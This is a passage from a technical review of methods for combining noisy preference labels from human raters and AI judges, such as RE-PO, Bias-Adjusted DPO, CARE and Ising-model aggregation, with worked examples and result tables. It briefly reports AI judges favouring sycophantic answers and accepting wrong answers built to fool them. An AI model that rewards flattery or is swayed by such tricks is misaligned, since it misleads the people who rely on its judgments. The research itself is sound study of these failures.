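Calibration is a strong assumption, because the model learns its probabilities from the same labels. Suppose perfectly careful raters each choose A 80% of the time in a certain kind of pair, but an overconfident model predicts 99%. Matching a careful rater's 80% rate then requires 0.99η + 0.01(1 − η) = 0.8, so the rater's estimated reliability, η, is only 0.81. The paper acknowledges that the method might fail if the language model starts out badly misaligned.

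### RE-PO on real and artificially noisy labels

In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two experts compared every pair of responses, and nobody belonged to both groups. *RE-PO* estimates the reliability of each of the 227 raters and compares the resulting language models with ones trained by ordinary DPO. The benchmark is AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

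| Model | Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 28.8% | 26.4% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO with RE-PO | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO with RE-PO | 41.1% | 44.4% |

The gains were similar with a different AI judge. The tail of raters with low estimated reliabilities persisted when the starting value changed from 0.80 to 0.99.

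Better models are only indirect evidence that the tail contains unreliable raters. RE-PO also helped on UltraFeedback data without rater identities, where it treated all the labels as coming from one rater. On Mistral 7B it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%, although the gain was only 2 to 3 points with other starting values for reliability. So some of the improvement on MultiPref may come from giving less weight to individual doubtful labels rather than from telling raters apart.

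A second experiment tests the reliability estimates directly. It treats GPT-4o's labels as the truth and simulates raters by adding controlled amounts of noise to copies of the UltraFeedback data. With one rater, the estimate stayed close to the true reliability as the noise increased. With two, the estimate correctly stayed steady for the rater whose labels were unaltered and fell for the other. This is good evidence that RE-PO can measure how often a rater is wrong, but neither experiment included a rater whose errors favoured a particular kind of response.

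### Different errors with the same reliability

Crowd-BT and RE-PO have the same weakness as the one-coin model for category labels. Suppose every pair has a clear right answer, and the longer response is better in half of them. Rater A errs at random on 20% of the pairs. Rater B is always right when the longer response is better, but wrongly chooses the longer one in 40% of the other pairs. Both raters have a reliability of 80%, so the two methods can't distinguish them even with unlimited data and a perfect language model. They then give too much weight to B's votes for longer responses and too little to B's votes for shorter ones, which are always right.

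*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) makes the same criticism of Crowd-BT. If the positions are random, a rater who always chooses the response on the left agrees with the truth about half the time. Crowd-BT therefore gives this rater a reliability near 0.5, as it would a rater who votes at random, although the first rater's next vote is entirely predictable.

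A biased rater can even appear attentive. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) uses EM to estimate the attentiveness, η, of chatbot users who choose between responses from a stronger model and a weaker one. It assumes that a user prefers the stronger model with probability 0.5 + η(μ − 0.5), where μ is the rate at which a fully attentive user would prefer it. If μ is 0.7 and the stronger model also writes the longer response 70% of the time, a user who always picks the longer response will get the highest possible attentiveness score. The method also requires a value for μ, because an attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a mostly careless one with η = 0.2 and μ = 1 both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of pairs.

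If most raters share a bias, Crowd-BT can assign lower reliability to the unbiased raters. Suppose four raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 80% of the time, and a fifth, who ignores length, chooses it 50% of the time. Crowd-BT can match these rates exactly by giving the longer response a win probability of 0.8, the four biased raters a reliability of 1 and the fifth rater a reliability of 0.5. Pairs that differ in quality would raise the fifth rater's estimate, but the equally good pairs would still lower it.

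### Giving each rater a reaction to features

To describe such biases, the model needs to know which features of a comparison might influence a rater. Bugakova and colleagues add them in a model called factorBT. With probability c_k, rater k judges the items as Bradley-Terry assumes. Otherwise, the rater reacts to irrelevant features such as position or background design:

P(rater k prefers A) = c_k p + (1 − c_k) g_k

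Here g_k is the probability that the features alone would lead this rater to choose A. A rater who always picks the left item has a c_k near 0 and a g_k near 1 whenever A is on the left.

FactorBT was tested on 13,856 comparisons in which 624 crowd workers judged which of two texts was harder to read. Simulated raters who always chose the first text were then added until there were as many of them as real workers. Only FactorBT remained accurate. It was also the most accurate method before any simulated raters were added, which suggests that some real workers had a position bias.

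The results were less clear when the raters had different biases. In a comparison of search results, half of the added raters always chose the left page and half always chose the results from Yandex, the company that ran the study. Crowd-BT was more stable than factorBT there, and Bugakova and colleagues say this needs further study. In a separate simulation with about 40 votes per rater, the estimated reactions to two features correlated with the true ones at only 0.50 and 0.47. So factorBT can improve a ranking without measuring individual biases well.

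### Bias-Adjusted DPO

Ferrara and colleagues put the bias inside the log-odds, in a method called Bias-Adjusted DPO. The analyst first declares an attribute, such as length or a type of name. Let δ be 1 for a response that has the attribute and 0 for one that doesn't. The log-odds that rater k prefers A to B become

r_A − r_B + θ_k (δ_A − δ_B)

where θ_k is the extra reward that rater k gives to responses with the attribute. If a short response is better by 1 unit and a rater has a θ_k of 1.5 for length, the log-odds of choosing the short response are −0.5. The rater chooses it only 38% of the time, compared with 73% for an unbiased rater. If both responses have the attribute or neither does, the last term is zero and the label depends only on quality.

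The reward can still come from the language model through the DPO formula, because the bias is added to the reward difference and the prompt term cancels as before. Training adjusts the language model and the θ_k together. The bias term also changes how much the model learns from each label. Suppose two responses have equal reward under the language model. If a rater with a θ_k of 1.5 chooses the longer one, the update is proportional to 0.18, because the bias already explains most of the choice. It is proportional to 0.82 if the same rater chooses the shorter one. Ordinary DPO uses 0.5 in both cases.

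Unlike RE-PO, Bias-Adjusted DPO maximises the likelihood directly by gradient descent, without EM. It treats the rewards as unknown parameters instead of averaging over a hidden variable. But both methods estimate a common standard of quality from all the labels and describe each rater by their departures from it. Even the condition for the best θ_k resembles the M-step for numerical scores, which sets an offset to the rater's average residual. For a fixed language model, setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero gives

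times rater k chose the response with the attribute = times the model expects rater k to choose it

counting only pairs in which one response has the attribute. EM is one way of maximising a likelihood, so switching to gradient descent doesn't change what the labels can determine.

### What the votes can determine

Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes determine the difference between any two raters' biases, but not the average bias of the pool. The proof starts by noting that the loss is strictly convex in the log-odds of the judgments, so each judgment has the same log-odds in every best-fitting solution.

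Take two of these solutions, and write Δr and Δθ_k for the changes from one to the other. If A has the attribute and B doesn't, the log-odds stay the same only if

Δr_A − Δr_B + Δθ_k = 0

for every rater k who judged the pair. The first two terms are the same for all of these raters, so Δθ_k must be the same for all of them too. If one of them also judged another such pair with someone new, the new rater must have the same Δθ_k, and so on along the chain. If chains like this connect the whole pool, every bias changes by the same amount, −c, and the reward for the attribute rises by c.

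This change is always possible because adding c to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtracting c from every θ_k leaves all the log-odds unchanged. We can infer from the votes in the earlier five-rater example that the first four raters favour length by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than the fifth does, but not whether the four overvalue length or the fifth undervalues it.

As with numerical scores, the proof works only if all the raters are linked, directly or through other raters. Two raters are directly linked if they both judged at least one pair in which only one response has the attribute. Assigning raters to pairs at random normally links the whole pool. A separate problem is that the best-fitting θ_k is infinite for a rater who always chose the response with the attribute.

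Position bias is an exception to the theorem. A response has the same quality on the left as on the right, so differences in reward can't explain a preference for the left. If the order is random, unbiased raters will choose the left response half the time on average. Any lasting departure from half reveals a position bias, even if every rater shares it. Showing the same pair in both orders tests for this bias more directly.

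### Choosing the unknown constant

For an attribute such as length, someone has to decide how much of the raters' shared preference is bias. This decision greatly affects the trained model, because moving an amount c from the biases into the reward multiplies the odds of responses with the attribute by exp(c/β). With β = 0.1 and c = 0.34, the odds are multiplied by 30.

By default, Ferrara and colleagues start with every θ_k at zero and train from the reference model. In their experiments, most of the shared preference went into the average θ_k, so the language model used the attribute about as often as before. The likelihood is no higher for this outcome than for any other, and the speed of training affects which outcome occurs. In one test with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, quadrupling the language model's learning rate reduced the share of bias removed from 93% to 72%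 for one attribute and from 84% to 55% for another. The estimate of the average bias hardly changed. Because β is small, even a misassigned reward of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 1.6.

An analyst can instead choose a target rate for the attribute. Ferrara and colleagues tried this on models that DPO had already biased. They trained each model further on its own answers, without human labels, using swapped names and a fixed offset in the log-odds. The exact offset from the formula only reduced the probability of a woman's name from 96% to 74%, so they increased it based on trial runs. With the larger offset, the probability averaged 50% across three models.

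A target like this makes sense for names in a signature but not for length, since some questions need long answers. Judgments from raters known to be unbiased would determine the constant without a target, but the paper leaves that for future work.

### A test with planted biases

To check the estimates, Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 raters with known biases. They took 7,177 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and signed each response with a first name that signals a gender and a race. In a fifth of the pairs, the two responses were identical apart from the name. The raters cast four votes on each pair, favouring women's names and names associated with Black people by about 1 unit of log-odds on average. All three groups of 20 raters favoured women's names, but one leaned slightly against the names associated with Black people.

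The table shows the probability that the trained models assign to each kind of name. The first version of Bias-Adjusted DPO fits one bias for the whole pool, and the second fits an average bias plus an individual deviation for each rater.

| Model and type of name | Before | DPO | One bias for the pool | Individual biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, women's names | 50% | 96% | 55% | 54% |
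| Qwen 0.5B, names associated with Black people | 52% | 99% | 61% | 60% |
| Llama 8B, women's names | 47% | 97% | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 8B, names associated with Black people | 52% | 99% | 56% | 55% |

Bias-Adjusted DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift that DPO caused, without lowering the quality scores from an AI judge. A third model, Mistral 7B, gave similar results.

The estimated individual biases correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. The higher correlation for race makes sense because the raters differed more on it. Each rater had about 430 training votes, roughly 160 of them on pairs that differed in a given attribute. That is enough to estimate θ_k with a standard error of about 0.2, compared with a standard deviation of 0.8 for the biases within each group.

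Estimates can correlate highly with the true biases and still be too large or too small. For race, the three groups' true average biases were 2.62, −0.34 and 1.11, but the estimates were 1.90, −0.22 and 0.83. The estimated gap between the two most different groups was therefore 28% too small, although by the theorem unlimited data would determine it. Training may have stopped before the estimates reached their best values. The test also favoured the method because the simulated votes came from the same formula that the method fits.

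Rater identities made almost no difference to the trained language models, which are not given those identities, so only the average bias can affect their answers. Identities did help predict individual raters' votes. On held-out pairs that differed in race, the individual bias estimates predicted 75% of votes correctly, the same as the planted biases, while a single bias estimate for the whole pool predicted 65%. For the dissenting group, the single estimate did no better than chance.

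A single bias estimated for all raters also tends to be too small when their biases differ. At their average biases, the three groups would choose a name associated with a Black person in 93%, 42% and 75% of otherwise identical pairs. The average is 70%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, well below the true average bias of 1.13. The method estimated 0.62 to 0.68, which helps explain why it removed less of the racial bias than of the gender bias in the smaller model.

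### Length bias among real raters

Nobody knows the true biases of the MultiPref raters, so the test on that corpus is less direct. Ferrara and colleagues counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. One response was long by this definition in 59% of the judgments, and raters chose it in 73% of those.

They measured the average length of the trained model's answers and how accurately its implied rewards predicted held-out votes. If a model has learned to reward length as the raters do, it should predict their votes better when the two responses differ in length than when they don't. The table lists this difference in accuracy as the gap, which should be close to zero for a model without the bias.

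| Training | Tokens, Qwen 0.5B | Gap | Tokens, Llama 8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| Bias-Adjusted DPO, one bias | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| Bias-Adjusted DPO, individual biases | 335 | 0.001 | 347 | 0.046 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 0.122 | 381 | 0.097 |

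Bias-Adjusted DPO removed about half of the length that DPO added. Part of that added length may have made the answers better, so the method did not necessarily remove half of the bias. The AI judge's scores can't show whether the added length helped, since its scores for the Llama models rose with the length of their answers.

The way individual biases are parameterized affects how much of the added length the method removes. With 227 separate parameters and no shared average, it removed only 17%, and almost as much, 16%, when the votes were assigned to random raters. Only one rater's votes update each parameter, so the average of the parameters moves slowly. Writing each bias as a shared average plus a deviation lets every relevant vote update the average.

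The other methods failed in different ways. R-DPO penalises length directly and reduced it more, but its negative gap means that the model had started to favour the shorter response when lengths differed. At the strength its developers recommend, R-DPO cut answers to 138 tokens and increased the use of Markdown. SamPO, which adjusts DPO's reward calculation so that both responses contribute the same number of tokens, made answers longer than DPO did.

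Group-DRO gives extra weight to groups of raters whose votes the model predicts badly, so it does not correct a preference that all the groups share. It removed only 4 to 18% of the shift in names and none of the added length. EM-DPO, which uses EM to sort raters into types with different preferences, put at least 54 of the 60 simulated raters into one type and left the gender bias almost unchanged.

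A single run of Crowd-PrefRL by Ferrara and colleagues comes closest to testing reliability weights on this problem. They adapted the method to give less weight to raters whose votes fit worst, and the resulting answers averaged 386 tokens, compared with 385 for DPO. They did not test RE-PO, but it also has no parameter for a shared preference for length.

### Biases that nobody declared

Bias-Adjusted DPO corrects only for attributes that the analyst declares and a program can detect in the responses. When Ferrara and colleagues declared gender but not race in the simulated data, the racial bias stayed at 99%. The correction for gender also got worse, removing 28% of the shift instead of 89%, because the model had learned to sign mainly with Black women's names and the uncorrected racial bias therefore also favored women's names.

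RE-PO's label probabilities might help analysts find attributes worth declaring. *RE-PO* describes a prompt that asked for a single category number. The recorded winner gave the right number but then invented and answered a long series of unrelated questions, while the loser gave the right number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a probability of 0.037 that this label was correct. If one rater's doubtful labels often favoured rambling answers like this one, length would be an obvious attribute to test. This approach would work best for biases that few raters share, because a language model trained on a widely shared bias will tend to treat the biased labels as correct.

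## Errors shared by many raters or AI judges

If most raters make the same mistake, the models described so far tend to treat it as the truth and count the accurate raters as biased.

### A biased majority

Suppose five raters label 100 answers as good or bad. Half the answers are good, and 20 of the 50 bad ones are long. Raters A, B and C call every long bad answer good and label everything else correctly. Raters D and E are always right.

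| Answers | Number | A, B and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | Good | Good |
| Short and bad | 30 | Bad | Bad |
| Long and bad | 20 | Good | Bad |

The Dawid-Skene model can explain these votes in two ways. In the true account, half the answers are good, and A, B and C each call 40% of the bad ones good. In the majority's account, 70 answers are good, A, B and C never err, and D and E each reject 20 of the 70, a miss rate of 29%. EM can settle on either one, depending on where it starts. The log-likelihoods are

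true account: 50 log(0.5) + 30 log(0.5 × 0.6³) + 20 log(0.5 × 0.4³) = −170

majority's account: 50 log(0.7 × 0.714²) + 30 log(0.3) + 20 log(0.7 × 0.286²) = −145

The votes are therefore about 100 billion times as likely under the majority's account as under the true one. Because the model assumes independent errors, three raters must make the same 20 mistakes by coincidence under the true account, but only two must under the majority's. More data makes the problem worse: with 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the gap between the log-likelihoods grows from 25 to 254. If C were accurate, the true account would have the higher log-likelihood, −137 compared with −187.

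An analyst could tell from the votes that some raters err together, but not which ones. If errors were independent and the majority's account were correct, D and E would disagree with each other on about 29 of the 70 answers it treats as good, but they never do. The true account also conflicts with independence, since A, B and C should split on 36 of the 50 bad answers and never do.

### Shared biases in AI judges and reward models

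AI judges do err together. In the panel of nine judges, all nine were wrong on the same 51 items. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) attributes such correlations to shared training data, similar architectures, reused prompts and common failure modes.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five preferences that models might share: for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it. The model then rewrote the results to remove the feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people, four reward models and three AI judges compared each pair.

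The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

A strong shared preference is not always an error, however. Models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in only 60.1%, yet the reward models disagreed with people least about lists, at about 15%. An analyst who saw only the models' votes might have picked lists as the most obvious bias.

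Part of the pattern probably comes from the reward models' training data, since all four learned from the same collection of preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 of these pairs, when only one response used jargon, the labellers had preferred that response 54.4% of the time. When only one used list formatting, they had preferred it 65.5% of the time. The reward models seem to have exaggerated some of these tendencies. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

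Because the four reward models share this source, they provide little evidence about whether reward models trained on different data would have the same biases. The three AI judges come from different companies, so their shared bias towards sycophancy is better evidence of a general problem. But the published results are mostly averages over models, which show a common direction but not how often the models erred on the same pairs.

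Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the response with more of a given feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the reward models had not favoured those features more than people did. Correcting a preference can therefore do harm if the preference is not a bias.

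### How CARE models shared influences

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses the judges' scores to try to separate quality from shared biases. Its model has one hidden quality factor and one or more hidden confounders, which are influences other than quality, such as wordiness, that affect several judges at once.

CARE starts with the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. If the scores are Gaussian, meaning jointly normal, an entry of zero means that two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other variables in the matrix are known. If the matrix included quality and the confounders, most entries for pairs of judges should be zero, because few judges would have any direct connection. Since the hidden factors are missing from the data, nearly all the judges look connected. The observed precision matrix is

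Θ = S − L

S contains the direct connections between judges and is sparse (mostly zeros). L contains the connections that arise through the hidden factors. If factor f has link strengths k_f with the judges, it contributes k_f k_fᵀ/d_f to L, where d_f is a scale for that factor. The rank of L is therefore no higher than the number of hidden factors. With ten judges and two factors, L has 55 distinct entries, but we can compute them all from 20 link strengths if we absorb each factor's scale into its link strengths.

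To find the two parts, CARE minimises

½‖Θ̂ − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖_*)

The first term measures how badly S − L fits the estimated precision matrix Θ̂. The penalty ‖S‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, pushes weak direct connections to zero. The penalty ‖L‖_*, the sum of the singular values of L, keeps the number of hidden factors small. The constants γ and τ set the strengths of the penalties.

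CARE-SVD, the version for numerical scores, then calculates the eigenvectors of L. Each eigenvector shows how strongly each judge is connected to one factor, and its eigenvalue measures the factor's strength. CARE-SVD assumes the strongest factor is quality and weights the judges accordingly. In practice, Zhao and colleagues also subtract the other factors' eigenvectors, each multiplied by its factor's strength, from these weights. In their simulations, this improved results when the factors overlapped and made them slightly worse when they didn't.

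For two-way judgments, CARE-Tensor assumes that quality is either good or bad and that one confounder is either present or absent, which makes four possible states. It works as follows:

1. Use S to sort the judges into three groups with no strong direct connections between them.
2. For each item, multiply together the scores of every trio of judges with one from each group, and average the products over all items. The result is a three-dimensional table, or tensor.
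3. Decompose the table into four components, one for each state. Each component gives the frequency of the state and every judge's average score for it.
4. Calculate how high each state scores on the strongest factor in L, and call the top two states good.
5. Use Bayes' rule to find the probability that each item is in one of the good states.

This extends the method for recovering error tables from three raters, using groups of judges instead of single raters and four hidden states instead of two. Its accuracy depends heavily on how the judges are grouped. In a simulation with 12 judges, grouping them at random increased the error in the estimated averages more than tenfold.

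### Results by dataset

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with panels of 11 to 20 open-weight language models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters each. The first table shows the average absolute error on six sets of scores. The last comparison method is the most accurate of the four alternatives they tried, which include majority voting and averaging.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Average | Best alternative | CARE-SVD |
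|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET, simplified sentences | 31.15 | 33.66 | 29.07 | 27.63 |
| FeedbackQA, answers to questions | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Review-5K, research papers | 2.61 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 1.96 |
| OpenAI summaries | 1.42 | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| UltraFeedback, chatbot answers | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Yelp, customer reviews | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

CARE-SVD had the lowest error on every dataset. The paper's headline figure is a 26.8% reduction in error relative to majority voting on UltraFeedback, but majority voting is a poor way to combine numerical scores. The reduction is 9% relative to a simple average on the same dataset. Compared with the best alternative on each dataset, the reductions range from 3% for the summaries to 25% for Yelp.

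The second table shows accuracy on two-way judgments. The best alternative is now the most accurate of seven.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best alternative | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, preferred answer | 51.7% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | 69.1% | 73.5% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
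| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP, preferred answer | 62.6% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| OpenAI summaries, preferred one | 60.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

The Dawid-Skene model did about 15 percentage points worse than majority voting on both PKU datasets. Correlated errors could explain this, but the paper doesn't test it. At least one version of CARE beat all the alternatives on five of the six datasets, but the two versions sometimes differed widely in accuracy. On SHP, CARE-Tensor was 15 points more accurate than CARE-SVD, which did worse than majority voting.

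CARE's advantage also depends partly on trusted labels. The estimation doesn't use them, but Zhao and colleagues chose the penalty strengths by measuring accuracy on 15% of the data. Choosing between CARE-SVD and CARE-Tensor for a new dataset would probably require some labels too.

CARE-Tensor did particularly well on wrong answers designed to fool AI judges. Majority voting accepted 67% of the wrong answers built around the phrase "Thought process:", while CARE-Tensor accepted none. For the word "Solution", the acceptance rate fell from 56% with majority voting to 37% with CARE-Tensor. CARE-Tensor can therefore overrule a majority of judges in some cases, although the improvement varied a lot between tricks.

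### When the strongest shared factor is not quality

CARE-SVD treats the strongest shared factor as quality, and the scoring tests supported this rule. Zhao and colleagues tried each factor as the quality factor, and the strongest gave the lowest error on every dataset with more than one usable factor. On Review-5K, for example, the error was 1.95 with the strongest factor and 2.22 with the next best. FeedbackQA and the OpenAI summaries had only one usable factor, so CARE's gains there probably came mostly or entirely from weighting the judges better rather than from removing a shared bias.

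Another test added two artificial judges to a FeedbackQA panel of ten language models and two people. One artificial judge scored answers by length. Its link to the strongest factor was 0.10, and its link to the second factor was 0.74. The two people had links of 0.34 to the strongest factor and less than 0.1 to the second. CARE therefore separated quality from length correctly. But this test was much easier than the example with five raters, in which the majority had the bias, because only one small language model had a strong link to the length factor apart from the artificial judge.

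The rule can also fail because of the items being judged. Suppose every judge adds 1 point for each unit of quality and half a point for each unit of wordiness. If quality and wordiness are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1 across the answers, quality contributes 1 to the variance of each judge's scores and wordiness contributes 0.25. But if the answers come from models of similar ability, the standard deviation of quality might be only 0.3. Quality would then contribute 0.09, and wordiness would be the strongest shared factor even though the judges had not changed. This could easily happen when developers compare two versions of the same model.

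Zhao and colleagues simulated a case where the rule fails, using 36 judge features. Nine depended only on quality, 24 only on a confounder, and three on both. As they made the confounder stronger, the accuracy of CARE-SVD and the simpler methods fell towards chance, as we'd expect if the methods were estimating the confounder instead of quality.

CARE-Tensor remained accurate in this simulation, but Zhao and colleagues gave it the correct grouping of the features and used a small validation set to decide which of the recovered states were good. The three-way averages could separate the four states, but without the validation set the method would have needed another rule for labeling them.

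The same difficulty arises in the example with five raters. A model with a third class could fit the votes perfectly by putting the long bad answers in a class of their own. It would estimate that A, B and C call this class good and that D and E call it bad, but there would be no way to tell from the votes which raters were right.

When there is doubt about the strongest factor, Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing the factor that agrees best with a small set of human ratings. They also suggest a method that needs no labels, preferring a factor that affects competent judges about equally over one that affects only a few. This second method would reject a bias confined to a minority of judges, but not a preference for length that all the judges shared.

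### Why Gaussian scores cannot identify quality

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that this problem can remain even with unlimited data. They consider a panel whose scores depend on quality q and a nuisance factor c, with no random error:

x = uq + vc

Here x is the vector of the judges' scores for one item, and the vectors u and v give how strongly each judge responds to quality and to the nuisance factor, respectively. Both u and v have unit length, and they are orthogonal. The factors q and c are independent standard normal variables.

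Now rotate both the directions and the factors by an angle θ:

u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ, v′ = −u sin θ + v cos θ

q′ = q cos θ + c sin θ, c′ = −q sin θ + c cos θ

Multiplying out gives u′q′ + v′c′ = uq + vc, so every score stays the same. The new factors q′ and c′ are also independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Taking u′ as the direction of quality therefore fits the scores as well as taking u, for any θ between 0 and 90 degrees.

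In a panel of four judges with u = (½, ½, ½, ½) and v = (½, ½, −½, −½), all four respond equally to quality. The nuisance factor, say wordiness, raises the scores of judges 1 and 2 and lowers those of judges 3 and 4. Rotating u and v by 45 degrees gives u′ = (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and v′ = (0, 0, −0.71, −0.71). In this second account, judges 1 and 2 respond only to quality, and judges 3 and 4 respond only to the nuisance factor. After a 45-degree rotation in the other direction, only judges 3 and 4 respond to quality.

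Under all three accounts, judges 1 and 2 always agree, judges 3 and 4 always agree, and the two pairs are uncorrelated. But an analyst should average all four judges under the first account, use only judges 1 and 2 under the second, and only judges 3 and 4 under the third.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the rotation problem in their appendix, and CARE-SVD avoids it by adding the assumptions that the factors differ in strength and that their link strengths are orthogonal. The data then determine the set of directions, but an analyst still has to decide which one represents quality.

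The assumption of orthogonality is also hard to defend for a bias that all judges share. If every judge gives higher scores both to better answers and to longer ones, the product of the two link strengths is positive for each judge, so the products can't add up to zero, as orthogonality requires. Zhao and colleagues prove that CARE-SVD tolerates small departures from orthogonality, but a shared preference for length could cause a large one.

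The theorem doesn't rule out separating the factors when the scores aren't Gaussian. A Gaussian distribution is fully described by its averages and covariances, so averaging the products of three judges' scores adds nothing. When quality takes only two values, these averages can add information, which CARE-Tensor uses to separate the hidden states. The method still needs a way to tell which states are good, much as an analyst using the Dawid-Skene model has to choose between swapped classes. Similarly, pairwise votes don't determine the raters' average bias. Shin and Sala get the missing information by having the judges score rewritten versions of the same answers.

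### Modelling dependence between judges

Instead of looking for hidden factors, an analyst can model the dependence between judges directly. Balasubramanian and colleagues use Ising models, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let J_i be 1 if judge i votes yes and 0 if not. For items of a given true class,

P(votes) ∝ exp(Σ_i h_i J_i + Σ_{i<k} W_ik J_i J_k)

The number h_i reflects judge i's tendency to vote yes. The coupling W_ik is positive if judges i and k tend to vote yes together, and negative if a yes from one makes a yes from the other less likely. Each true class has its own h and may also have its own W. Applying Bayes' rule gives

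log-odds of yes = constant + Σ_i a_i J_i + Σ_{i<k} b_ik J_i J_k

where a_i and b_ik are the differences in h_i and W_ik between the two classes. Suppose two judges each have a_i = 1, but they often vote yes together by mistake, so b_ik = −0.8. Two yes votes then add 1.2 to the log-odds instead of 2. If the couplings are the same in both classes, every b_ik is zero and the best rule is an ordinary weighted vote.

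Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that methods that assume independence can keep making errors however many judges they use. The following example satisfies the conditions of their theorem. On safe items, 30% of the judges vote "harmful". On 70% of harmful items, 93% of the judges vote "harmful", but on the other 30%, only 7% do. Each judge is better than chance, voting "harmful" on 67% of harmful items overall. With a large panel, a method that assumes independence will label the items with a 7% vote share safe. If half of all items are harmful, its error rate approaches 15%.

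A model with couplings can do much better, because a 7% share of "harmful" votes is typical of some harmful items but not of safe ones. The model's error rate falls to zero as the panel grows. If safe items also received "harmful" votes from 7% of the judges, no method could separate them from the harmful items that the panel misses.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their models with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They fitted their models by EM without the correct labels. The weighted vote in the table assumes independence, and its weights also come from EM.

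| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, same couplings | Ising, couplings by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The most flexible model was 7 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the weighted vote, which is good evidence that these judges' votes depend on one another enough to affect accuracy. Its drawback is that it has more parameters. With six judges it has 43, compared with 13 for Dawid-Skene, and the results in the table use between 1,000 and 3,000 items.

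Modelling dependence doesn't solve the example with five raters, though. An Ising model can let A, B and C make the same mistakes in the true account, or let D and E do so in the majority's account. Either way, it can match the frequencies of the three vote patterns exactly, so both accounts have a log-likelihood of −103. The likelihood no longer favours the majority's account, but it doesn't favour the true one either. If EM starts from the majority vote, it will stay with the majority's account.

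### Surprisingly popular answers

Another approach uses each judge's votes to predict the other judges' votes. Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed the original version for human crowds in 2017. Their rule chooses the answer that receives more votes than expected, even if another answer receives more votes overall.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapt the rule to AI judges by estimating the expected votes from past answers, without any correct labels. For each judge, they calculate how often it gives a particular answer when a second judge casts the same vote as on the current item. They average this over the other judges, then add up the averages for the whole panel.

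For the long bad answers in the example with five raters, this calculation predicts 3.17 votes for "good", but only three raters vote that way. "Bad" is therefore surprisingly popular, and the rule correctly overrules the majority. But if the long answers were good and D and E were wrong, the votes would be identical and the rule would overrule a correct majority.

The result is also fragile. Ai and colleagues first shuffle the answer labels at random for each question, so that each judge can be described by a single accuracy. After shuffling, the predicted number of votes for "good" is exactly three, and the rule favors neither answer. Shuffling also discards information about directional bias, such as whether a judge calls bad answers good more often than it calls good answers bad.

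Ai and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the surprisingly popular rule gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than majority voting. They suggest that AI judges have less of the systematic bias that the rule relies on in human crowds, so they propose a variant called inverse surprising popularity (ISP). Their main analysis assumes independent errors, but they also extend the theory to dependent judges.

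Ai and colleagues report that their methods consistently beat majority voting, but Shin and Sala found mixed results when they compared ISP with CARE on panels of up to 20 open-weight judges. The table shows accuracy on Shin and Sala's six sets of two-way judgments.

| Dataset | Majority vote | ISP | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 57.1% | 57.2% | 59.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
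| LIAR2, political claims | 67.8% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 66.8% |
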